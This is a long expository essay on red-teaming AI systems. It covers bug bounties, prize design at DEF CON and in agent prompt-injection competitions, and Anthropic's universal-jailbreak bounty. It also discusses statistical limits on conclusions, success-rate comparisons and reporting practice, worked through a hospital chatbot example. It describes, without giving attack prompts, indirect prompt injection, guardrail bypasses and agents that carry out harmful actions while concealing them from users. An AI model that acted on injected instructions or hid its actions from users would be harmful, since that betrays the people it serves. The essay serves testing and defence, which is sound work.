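Sponsors can also steer testers with money. In an open call, a sponsor invites anyone who meets its conditions to test a system, mostly by whatever methods they like. A competition runs for a fixed time and awards prizes, while a bug bounty usually stays open and pays for each valid finding. Because the sponsor doesn't pick or supervise these testers, it steers them mainly through what is in scope, what counts as a valid finding and how much it pays.

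Google's software bounty is a typical example, and *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards for different kinds of flaw. Outsiders send in reports, and Google's engineers judge how serious each flaw is, link duplicate reports and set the final reward, which may be lower if the report is poor. Most reports don't lead to a bug that a product team has to fix. In 2023 Google paid 632 people from 68 countries.

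In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage and colleagues (2020) discussed similar bounties for AI systems as a formal way for outsiders to raise concerns, but warned that there might be too few bounty hunters to give strong assurances. An early OpenAI trial did attract more than 1,500 submissions about ChatGPT for prizes worth $20,000 in total, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), although the number of submissions doesn't show how many were any good.

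### What an hour of testing pays

Suppose the hospital opens the copy of its chatbot to the public. It pays $50 for an easy flaw, such as an insulting answer, and $1,000 for a rare one, such as the details of another patient's appointment. A tester finds an easy flaw every two hours, which pays $25 an hour, or a rare one every 50 hours, which pays $20 an hour. She earns more by looking for easy flaws, even though a rare one pays twenty times as much.

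Many bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw. If the tester has a one-in-five chance of being first with an easy flaw, easy flaws pay her $5 an hour on average, and looking for the rare flaw becomes the better choice, assuming nobody else is looking for it. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Payment rule | Easy flaw, per hour | Rare flaw, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Every valid report earns the reward | $25 | $20 |
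| Only the first report earns it; one-in-five chance on the easy flaw, no rivals on the rare one | $5 | $20 |
| Only the first report earns it; one-in-five chance on both | $5 | $4 |
| Every valid report earns it; rare flaw pays $1,500 | $25 | $30 |

Even when looking for the rare flaw pays better on average, a tester who spends a 40-hour week on it has about a 45% chance of finding nothing. Testers who live on bounties might therefore prefer small, regular payments, though those with a salary may not mind the risk.

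The first-reporter rule keeps the hospital from paying five times for one flaw, but somebody still has to read all five reports. A crowd of testers can produce many duplicates. In the second Helsinki experiment, the students' free testing produced about 279 findings but only 40 different faults. Under a first-reporter rule, about six out of seven findings would have earned nothing. The students were not competing for money and could not see one another's results, so a real bounty might produce fewer duplicates, or more if everyone goes for the easiest reward.

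Pay can therefore create the kind of bias that the delegation model describes. Here the sponsor causes the bias, so the sponsor can also correct it. In the example, any reward above $1,250 makes the rare flaw more attractive on average, even if every valid report earns the full sum.

### Two contests at DEF CON

The DEF CON contest of August 2023 grew out of a partnership with the White House and let visitors choose among eight AI models. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes widely accessible challenges in which people looked for single prompts that drew unwanted responses from several models. These challenges probably help explain why personal data and passwords came up much more often there than among Anthropic's crowdworkers.

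The 2024 contest had stricter rules. Testers targeted a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and a filter meant to block harmful requests. A flaw counted only if it significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model and its guardrails should behave. According to CSET, testers also had to show that their input was statistically likely to produce the bad output. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single bad answer may be a fluke.

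*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-day event in which 495 people submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 available. The judges sent most reports back at the first check because the flaw was not significant enough. Most often, the tester had shown one example of a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic.

The event is a good illustration of how pay steers testers because the judges changed the bounties on the first day. To keep people interested, they introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single prompts alongside a $500 bounty for systematic failures. Testers then produced many single prompts that got around the guardrails, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying $50 for them. While both bounties were available, proving a systematic failure made financial sense only if it took less than ten times as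 long as finding a single prompt.

However, the small bounties may have been worth the trouble. One security engineer was frustrated when the judges rejected his single prompts, and again when they withdrew the $50 bounty for them. After several discussions with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in all, almost a third of the money paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

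They recommend keeping a small reward for single examples but capping how much testers can collect from it. This seems sensible for a two-day event full of newcomers, but there is less reason to pay for practice in a permanent bounty with experienced testers.

The model card also steered testers, though perhaps less than intended. Its writers had deliberately included claims that the model could not meet, such as support for all common uses of a language model. Most testers still concentrated on getting harmful answers past the filter, as one would expect from an audience of hackers. But one participant with a background in policy research took the card to mean that the model could give legal advice. He showed, without needing a clever attack, that it readily did so, sometimes with invented facts. The organisers then changed the card to rule out that use.

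The results of an open call can also reflect mistakes in its set-up. While reading the reports, the judges discovered that they had connected the filter to the model more permissively than intended. The filter prompted the model to refuse harmful requests, when it should have inserted a guaranteed refusal. Many of the reported flaws were therefore partly due to this connection, which the participants could not see.

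### Competitions on AI agents

Contests now test what AI agents do with tools such as email or payment systems, as well as what chatbots say. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou and colleagues, 2025) analyses a month-long competition on agents that the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran in March and April 2025. The follow-up competition deals only with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an early round. The figures per person and per attack below are calculated from the totals.

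| | Agent challenge, 2025 | Indirect injection round |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| AI models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | About $86 |
| Prize money per successful attack | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

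In both competitions, the sponsors chose the objective. For example, testers might have to make a medical assistant reveal another patient's records. In the 2025 challenge, testers had to write their attacks by hand and keep successful ones private until 30 days after it ended. They didn't know which company's model they were attacking and could be disqualified for trying to find out.

The prize rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the money as follows:

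- $86,000 went to leaderboards for the people who broke the most behaviours, with between 40 and 100 winners on each.
- $45,000 was for sharing out equally among successful attacks, up to a limit of 15,000.
- $25,800 went into $300 bonuses for the first person to break a model on every behaviour introduced in a given week or weeks.
- $10,000 went to testers who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused.
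- $5,000 went to newcomers, with $100 each for the first 50 to succeed.

The shared pots made each success worth less as the number of successes grew. A $15,000 pot would pay $5 per success if there were 3,000 successes, but only $1 if there were 15,000. The sponsors could therefore fix their costs in advance, which they can't easily do with a bounty that pays a set price for every valid finding.

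A tester could score only once for each combination of model and behaviour. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, there were up to 968 combinations. This rule discouraged testers from repeatedly submitting the same success, but it also meant that they scored nothing for finding a second, unrelated weakness in the same combination. The best strategy was to find an attack that worked almost anywhere and use it on as many combinations as possible.

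Such attacks are useful to developers, because a weakness shared by many models is more serious than one confined to a single scenario. But the number of successes is a poor measure of the number of different weaknesses. In the later round, Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates for the same model and behaviour. They then found 63 nearly identical attacks, all by one tester, that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Three smaller groups of nearly identical attacks also each came from a single tester. The researchers warn that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

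The sponsors spent $10,000, about 6% of the prize money, on rewards for finding wrongful refusals, which testers would otherwise ignore. A developer could make an agent safe by having it refuse almost everything, and a competition that rewarded only successful attacks would never reveal that the agent was refusing legitimate requests. Each example a tester submitted had to be meaningfully different from their others.

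For the later competition, the organisers also changed what counted as a success. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user no sign of it in its final answer. Testers got Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to carry out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these also met the conditions for the answer, so the reported success rate was 8.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%, and about three quarters of its harmful actions failed those conditions. A sponsor worried about deleted files might prefer to count every harmful action, since the files are gone whether or not the agent mentions them.

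To spread testers across the models, the organisers gave the models different false names for each participant and listed the names alphabetically. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Testers could still switch models at any time, and they made about 19,600 attempts on the weakest model and 12,000 on the strongest. They may have favoured models that were easier to break, as one would expect when prizes depend on the number of successes, but two models are not enough to show this.

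NIST, whose AI centre helped to analyse the data, also reports that testers broke every model at least once. The organisers have since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Each round uses new scenarios and models, which should make it harder for testers to win with old attacks. Reflection and other developers are sponsoring a three-week bounty that tests agents as customers use them, with the surrounding software in place.

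### One attack for eight questions

Anthropic demands more from people who test its models' safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a bounty programme in which testers receive eight harmful questions and try to find one general approach that gets detailed answers to all of them. An AI model scores the answers, and an answer succeeds if it gets at least half the score of the answer from a model without safeguards.

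A tester who gets an answer to just one of the eight questions hasn't reached the goal. This requirement avoids the flood of single prompts that the DEF CON judges faced, and it directs effort towards the weaknesses that a determined criminal would find most useful. But a single detailed answer to a dangerous question could do harm on its own. Anthropic would need another test to look for isolated failures, or failures on subjects outside its eight questions.

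Free access to a model can also attract people who have no interest in testing it. When counting attacks, Anthropic therefore leaves out anyone whose messages triggered a refusal from the safeguards 5% of the time or less. This is a reasonable way to exclude people who were using the model for homework, but it might also exclude the presumably rare attacker who was careful enough to seldom trigger the safeguards.

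### What higher rewards bought Google

The payment example implies that testers will look for rarer flaws if these pay enough. Google provided a test of this in July 2024, when it raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most sensitive services from $31,337 to $101,010. It left the maximum for the least sensitive services unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the bugs that outsiders reported between January 2023 and June 2024 with those from the following six months. Their data cover 957 bugs reported by 487 people.

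The total number of bugs rose by about 13 a month, or 37%, but the researchers could not confidently attribute this to the higher rewards. The evidence is stronger for the most sensitive services, where the number rose by three a month and a jump around the time rewards increased would rarely happen by chance. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Two other Google programmes, whose rewards stayed the same, showed no significant change.

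The change had less effect on reports of severe bugs in general, which rose by 55%, from 9.9 to 15.3 a month. The average payment for a severe bug more than tripled, from about $2,300 to $7,600. Multiplying these figures gives a monthly cost that rose from about $23,000 to $116,000. Each additional severe bug therefore cost Google roughly $17,000, which is more than the average payment because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported anyway. That may still be cheap if one of these bugs could have exposed millions of accounts.

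When pay rose, the number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of them was much more productive than earlier newcomers. Existing participants also turned to more valuable bugs. Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of participant: professionals who seek out higher pay, and people who find a flaw by accident and report it if the reward is worth the effort. If this is right, a sponsor who wants more occasional reporters should make reporting easier rather than raise the top prize.

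Most of the researchers work at Google and used its private data, so outsiders can't easily check the results. They counted each bug only once, so the study can't show whether higher rewards also brought more duplicates. It also ends just before people began, in 2025, to send bounty programmes large numbers of worthless reports written with AI, which reviewers sometimes could not keep up with. With AI, a report takes so little effort to write that even a small chance of a $50 reward makes it worth sending.

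### Publicity and cheap labour

Public contests offer sponsors good publicity as well as findings. The organisers of the 2025 agent challenge called it the largest public competition of its kind to date, and Reflection now describes the new bounty on agents as the largest and most realistic so far. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues warned that red teaming could become a stamp of approval. They found that developers were often vague about what they had done with the results, so a company could advertise its testing without showing that it had fixed anything.

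This criticism applies less to the 2024 DEF CON event, because the organisers published the changes they made to the model card. For the agent competition, Dziemian and colleagues shared each company's attack data with that company, and the full set with the British and American government institutes. They publicly released 95 successful attacks on one open model, none of which worked on the closed models. Holding back the rest makes sense for safety, but it leaves the testers with little means of checking whether the companies have used their work.

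The complaint about cheap labour also has some basis. In the 2025 challenge, prize money averaged $86 per participant, which wouldn't buy much of a professional's time, and participants made an average of about 900 attempts each. If an attempt took only a minute, which is a guess, they earned less than $6 an hour on average. Half the money went to leaderboard prizes, and anyone who had earned less than $100 in total was not paid and had to carry the sum over to a future competition. Gray Swan (2025) reports that the full $171,800 was awarded.

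Still, an average wage is a poor measure of what people get out of a contest they enter voluntarily. Some enjoy the challenge or want to learn, and in 2025 the ten most successful testers could have their job applications to Gray Swan and the UK institute fast-tracked. Contests are harder to defend when a company relies on them for work it would otherwise have to pay for. They are also harder to defend when the work is distressing, because paying only for success gives people a reason to go on when they would rather stop. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people tried to provoke harmful behaviour from language models in 45-minute sessions. They succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts, but found the work mentally demanding and emotionally taxing, and one asked to stop early.

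### What the public can contribute

One argument for public participation is that it brings in a variety of people. The policy researcher at DEF CON found a problem that the hackers there had mostly ignored. But an event open to anyone can still draw an unrepresentative group. McGregor and colleagues think they could judge all 200 reports partly because the participants had such similar backgrounds. With a broader public, they would have needed more experts in fields such as medicine and law to decide which reports were right.

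For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found that such events help people learn how AI models fail, which may be useful even if nobody finds a new flaw. But they describe an imbalance of power, because the public can test only systems that companies have already built. They ask whether the public is "an object being secured, or a resource being used".

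Larger prizes would not correct this imbalance, because the sponsor still decides what to build and which failures earn money. Singh and colleagues want people's everyday experience of harm to influence a system early in its development. A hospital following this advice would ask patients what could go wrong before it bought a chatbot, and could then offer bounties for the failures patients feared most.

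## What can be concluded from what free testers find or fail to find?

Suppose one of the hospital's testers gets the chatbot to reveal when another patient's appointment is. The hospital then knows that the chatbot can leak appointments. It doesn't matter how she chose her method, how many attempts she needed or whether her brief mentioned privacy. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. One such failure refutes the claim that the chatbot never leaks appointments, but doesn't show how often the chatbot leaks them.

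Somebody has to confirm the failure first, because chatbots make things up. The tester may have received a plausible time for an appointment that doesn't exist. The hospital can check this against the records of its invented patients. Automated judges make mistakes too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which the judge flagged answers as harmful although they contained only technical markers.

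If the testers find no leak, the hospital learns much less. The chatbot may be safe, or the testers may have been tired, unskilled or busy with something else. Free testing makes it especially hard to tell which, because the hospital didn't decide what the testers would try.

### What 300 failed attempts show

The rule of three, a shortcut from medical statistics, helps interpret a result of zero. If an event has not occurred in *n* independent attempts, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/*n*. For 300 attempts without a leak, the limit is about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths from keyhole operations.

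To see why, suppose the chatbot leaks in 1% of attempts. The chance of 300 attempts without a leak is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, and it would be even lower at any higher leak rate. In general, the limit for *n* attempts is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. This is roughly 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

The number of attempts that count, *n*, is hard to determine because free testers switch between subjects and repeat tricks they like. It may be much smaller than the number of attempts they made.

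| What the testers did in 300 attempts without a leak | Attempts that count | Highest leak rate compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Made 300 independent attempts to get another patient's details | 300 | 1% |
| Tried to get patients' details in 60 attempts, tested other things in the rest | 60 | 5% |
| Used 12 tricks 25 times each, where a trick works either always or never | 12 | 22% |

The limit also applies only to attempts drawn in the same way as the testers'. If all 300 were in English, the hospital has no limit for attempts in Polish. It also has no limit for attempts by a criminal who knows a trick that none of the testers thought of, because those attempts are drawn differently.

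Even a valid limit of 1% on the leak rate can sound safer than it is, because it applies to each attempt. At that rate, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one leak.

The hospital may also know something about the chatbot before the test starts. Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend using such knowledge in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002), and warn that deliberately cautious limits can lead to poor decisions later. If the previous version leaked twice in 100 similar attempts and the supplier has changed little since, pooling the results gives two leaks in 400 attempts, or 0.5%, which is a more sensible estimate than zero. If the supplier has replaced the underlying AI model, the old result should count for less.

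*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule is a poor basis for comparing systems. If one chatbot has no failures in 300 attempts and another has none in 3,000, the rule gives upper limits of 1% and 0.1% on their failure rates, but the difference shows only that the second was tested more.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

When testers find flaws, the overlap between two teams' findings may indicate how many are left to find. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks.

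Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in the chatbot and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If its 30 flaws are also 30% of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. The formula multiplies the two teams' totals and divides by the overlap: 40 × 30 / 12 = 100.

| Flaws in common | Estimated total | Different flaws found | Estimated number still hidden |
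|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 3 | 400 | 67 | 333 |

The chatbot could be the same in all three rows. If both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, they might share 20, and the estimate falls to 60. If one team specialises in stolen logins and the other in misleading questions, they might share only three, and the estimate rises to 400. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find, which is rarely true of free testers.

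Software researchers have used capture-recapture since at least 1993, when Vander Wiel and Votta applied it to design reviews. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001), Briand, El-Emam and colleagues tested it on inspections of requirements documents in which they knew the true number of defects. They pooled the results of two to six inspectors at a time and compared the estimates with that number.

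The estimates tended to be too low. No version of the method met the study's standard, a typical error of no more than 20% and no extreme outliers, with fewer than four inspectors. One of the better versions was typically 27% too low with three inspectors. With four or more, the best versions allowed for some defects being harder to find than others. A sponsor should therefore record who found each flaw, so that it can compare several lists instead of two.

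Others have proposed the method for finding security flaws. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* explains it using made-up figures for two independent searchers. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses it to predict the total number of bugs from the reports of a crowd of testers. An article from USENIX, an association for computing professionals, discusses whether the method could settle an old argument about whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each repair leaves attackers noticeably less to find only if they are sparse.

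Real data on overlap are hard to interpret. In the data set behind Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery*, at least two people independently discovered 15% to 20% of the vulnerabilities within a year. This low overlap could mean that many more vulnerabilities remain undiscovered, or that people look in different places. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, partly supports the second explanation. It found significant differences between the vulnerabilities that outside bounty hunters found, those internal teams found and those attackers exploited.

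The method also misses anything that none of the testers could have found. In the second Helsinki experiment, free testing found 40 faults and scripted testing found 44, with 38 in common. The formula gives a total of 46, which is the number the students had already found. They may have found everything that students with their training could find, but a professional might still have found more. A red team therefore has a decent reason to keep testing if the method estimates 42 hidden flaws, but even an estimate as low as ten would be a poor reason to stop.

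### When success rates can't be compared

Many sponsors report an attack success rate instead of a list of flaws. That rate depends on how they count successes as well as on the system. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study of two automated ways of getting Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests. The study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. But for each request, its own method produced 392 answers and picked the most promising, while the older method produced only one. An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the study's comparison to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

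They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests, undisguised, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 answers counted as a success. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88% on this model, although with a different judge. Repeated attempts alone may therefore explain much of the success that seemed to come from clever techniques.

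Many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, either. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were fine. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

Errors by the judge can also make equally safe systems look different. Suppose that two chatbots each give 50 harmful answers out of 100, and that an automated judge classifies 80% of each chatbot's answers correctly. For the first chatbot, the judge catches 38 of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, so the rate is 60%. In one study, the judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Anthropic's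 Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

These examples come from automated attacks on old models, but the same problems arise with human testers. In the early round of the competition on indirect prompt injection, people succeeded in about 3% of their attempts, yet they broke all 13 models. A company could truthfully advertise whichever figure suited it. The wording of the brief may also shift the success rate, as Feffer and colleagues found in simulations.

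Chouldechova and colleagues accept some comparisons, but they want researchers to define what they are measuring, compare like with like, check that the requests are harmful and report the judge's errors separately for each system. A hospital choosing between two chatbots could randomly assign similar testers to each, with the same brief and the same number of tries. The rates would still depend on those testers, but the hospital could learn something about the chatbots from the difference between the rates.

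### What a report has to state

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* lists questions for sponsors to answer before, during and after a test. Before the test, they should specify the model version, the existing safeguards, the failure they are looking for and why they gave it priority. They should then describe the testers, including possible blind spots, and the time, tools and access the testers had. Afterwards, they should state what the test cost, who may see the results and who is responsible for repairs.

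These questions address gaps in actual reports. Of six exercises the study examined, all from 2023 or earlier, only three had led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and none had its full cost published. The study also recommends that reports name any significant risks the testers knowingly left untested. This matters most when a test finds nothing, because readers otherwise tend to assume the testers looked everywhere.

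Computer security has had longer to develop such habits. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue that AI testers should adopt them, drawing on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about security red teams. None of the AI papers reported a preparatory stage in which the testers and the host agree on terms, and none of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. The teams may have done things that the papers left out.

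Sinha and colleagues want AI testers to define the attacker they are imitating, agree on rules for reporting and publication in advance, and share responsibility for following up. In their example of poor follow-up, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract a model's training data, and OpenAI fixed it, but Google later released models with the same weakness. A report should therefore say which other companies the testers have told.

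Opponents of this approach think AI differs too much from ordinary software, and that rules from computer security would impose the wrong structure while the technology is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether it is AI or not. Microsoft's red team takes a similar view in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes attacks on whole products and not just models. The opponents have a point about whom testers should imitate, because a chatbot can give a patient dangerous advice even when nobody is attacking it. But their argument gives little reason to oppose better reports, since testers can record the version and the untested areas and still test freely.

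For the hospital, the essential entries might look like this.

| Entry | The hospital's report | What a reader might otherwise assume |
|---|---|---|
| System | Copy of the whole chatbot, March version, privacy filter on | The result also applies to the June version |
| Brief | "Find out whether it will give one patient's details to somebody else" | The chatbot's medical advice is safe |
| Testers | Six people, two days each, no automated tools | A criminal with a month to spare would fail too |
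| Attempts | 300 conversations, 60 of them aimed at patients' details | All 300 count towards the limit on leaks |
| Success | A detail that matches the test records, checked by a second person | Invented appointments count as leaks |
| Rate | Share of conversations with a leak, one try each | The rate is comparable with a best-of-50 result |
| Not tested | Polish, voice messages | The testers found no problems there |
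| Follow-up | Supplier informed; the hospital will retest after the repair | The supplier has fixed everything |

### Sessions, notes and debriefings

The hospital can fill in these entries only if its testers keep track of what they do. In *Session-Based Test Management*, Bach (2000) describes how testers can do this without following a script. He and his brother James developed the method while leading an exploratory testing team, because Bach needed to know every day what the team had tested and found.

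The tester starts with a charter, such as analysing one menu of a mapping program and reporting where the risks are. She works on it for about 90 minutes without email, meetings or phone calls. She records notes, bugs and open questions on a session sheet, and estimates how much time she spent testing, investigating bugs and setting up. She also estimates how she divided the session between the charter and other problems that looked important. In a short debriefing, the test manager asks what happened, what she achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how she feels about it.

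The charter leaves the tester a lot of freedom. If she spends nearly the whole session on something else, the manager changes the charter to match what she did and can reuse the original for another session. The record is then accurate, and the area she skipped stays in the plan.

Counting sessions also shows how little testing each part of a product can get. In one of Bach's examples, a team has time for about 200 sessions over four weeks. The product has 25 major areas and the developers deliver two new versions a week, so each area can get one session per version. A manager who wants more sessions for the riskiest areas has to take them from other areas.

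The sheets show where testers spent their time, but not how well they used it. Bach warns that a persuasive tester could fool the manager, and that a confused or biased manager could distort the figures.

### Does the record-keeping get in the way?

A colleague of Bach's argued that experienced testers would object to the paperwork and that the structure would interfere with skills they already had. Bach largely conceded this, writing that good testing doesn't strictly need the structure, which suits situations where accountability is especially important.

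Bach's figures suggest that writing the sheets takes little time. Over two months, his testers spent about 28% of their working time on testing and at most 6% on setup, which included preparing equipment and reading manuals as well as writing the sheets. But another 61% went on work outside the sessions, including the debriefings, so the method took more time overall, much of it the manager's. When the team dropped the debriefings, the sheets became poor and the figures meaningless.

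Session sheets may also discourage some ideas, but this is harder to measure. A tester who expects to account for her 90 minutes may avoid a hunch that would be awkward to explain. Bach describes a single team and had no comparison group without session sheets, so his account can't show whether this happens.

With a chatbot, software can save every conversation, so the tester only has to note what she was trying to do and why. Sinha and colleagues recommend building such logging into testing tools. These notes seem worthwhile whenever somebody will rely on what the testers failed to find. A sponsor that only wants a list of flaws to repair can manage with fewer notes, because it can confirm each flaw separately.

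### Turning a discovery into a repeatable test

If a conversation leaks an appointment, the hospital will want to repeat it after the supplier's repair, so the tester should save the exact wording and the chatbot's version and settings. The hospital then has to run the conversation many times, because the chatbot's answers vary. The judges at DEF CON in 2024 similarly asked for evidence that a failure was systematic.

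Suppose the chatbot leaks in 8 of 50 runs before the repair and in none of 50 afterwards. By the rule of three, the leak rate for this conversation is now below about 6%, and 300 clean runs would lower the limit to 1%. The rule suits these runs better than free testing because the hospital makes every attempt the same way.

But the supplier may have blocked only the wording it saw. The hospital can guard against this by also testing versions with other names, clinics and phrasings, and by keeping some from the supplier. Many weaknesses in AI models have no known complete fix, so Sinha and colleagues recommend reporting the general class of weakness separately from each specific attack. For the hospital, the class might be that the chatbot answers differently when an appointment exists, and the saved conversation is one way to exploit it. Clean runs show that this conversation has probably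 stopped working, but others may still work.

The hospital therefore also needs people to explore the repaired area again. Bach's testers did this when they checked bug fixes, in case a repair had broken something nearby. His team could also queue charters for a new round of testing. A tester who picks up a repeated charter has the same goal as the previous tester but can choose different steps, so she may find a leak that replaying the saved conversations would not reveal.
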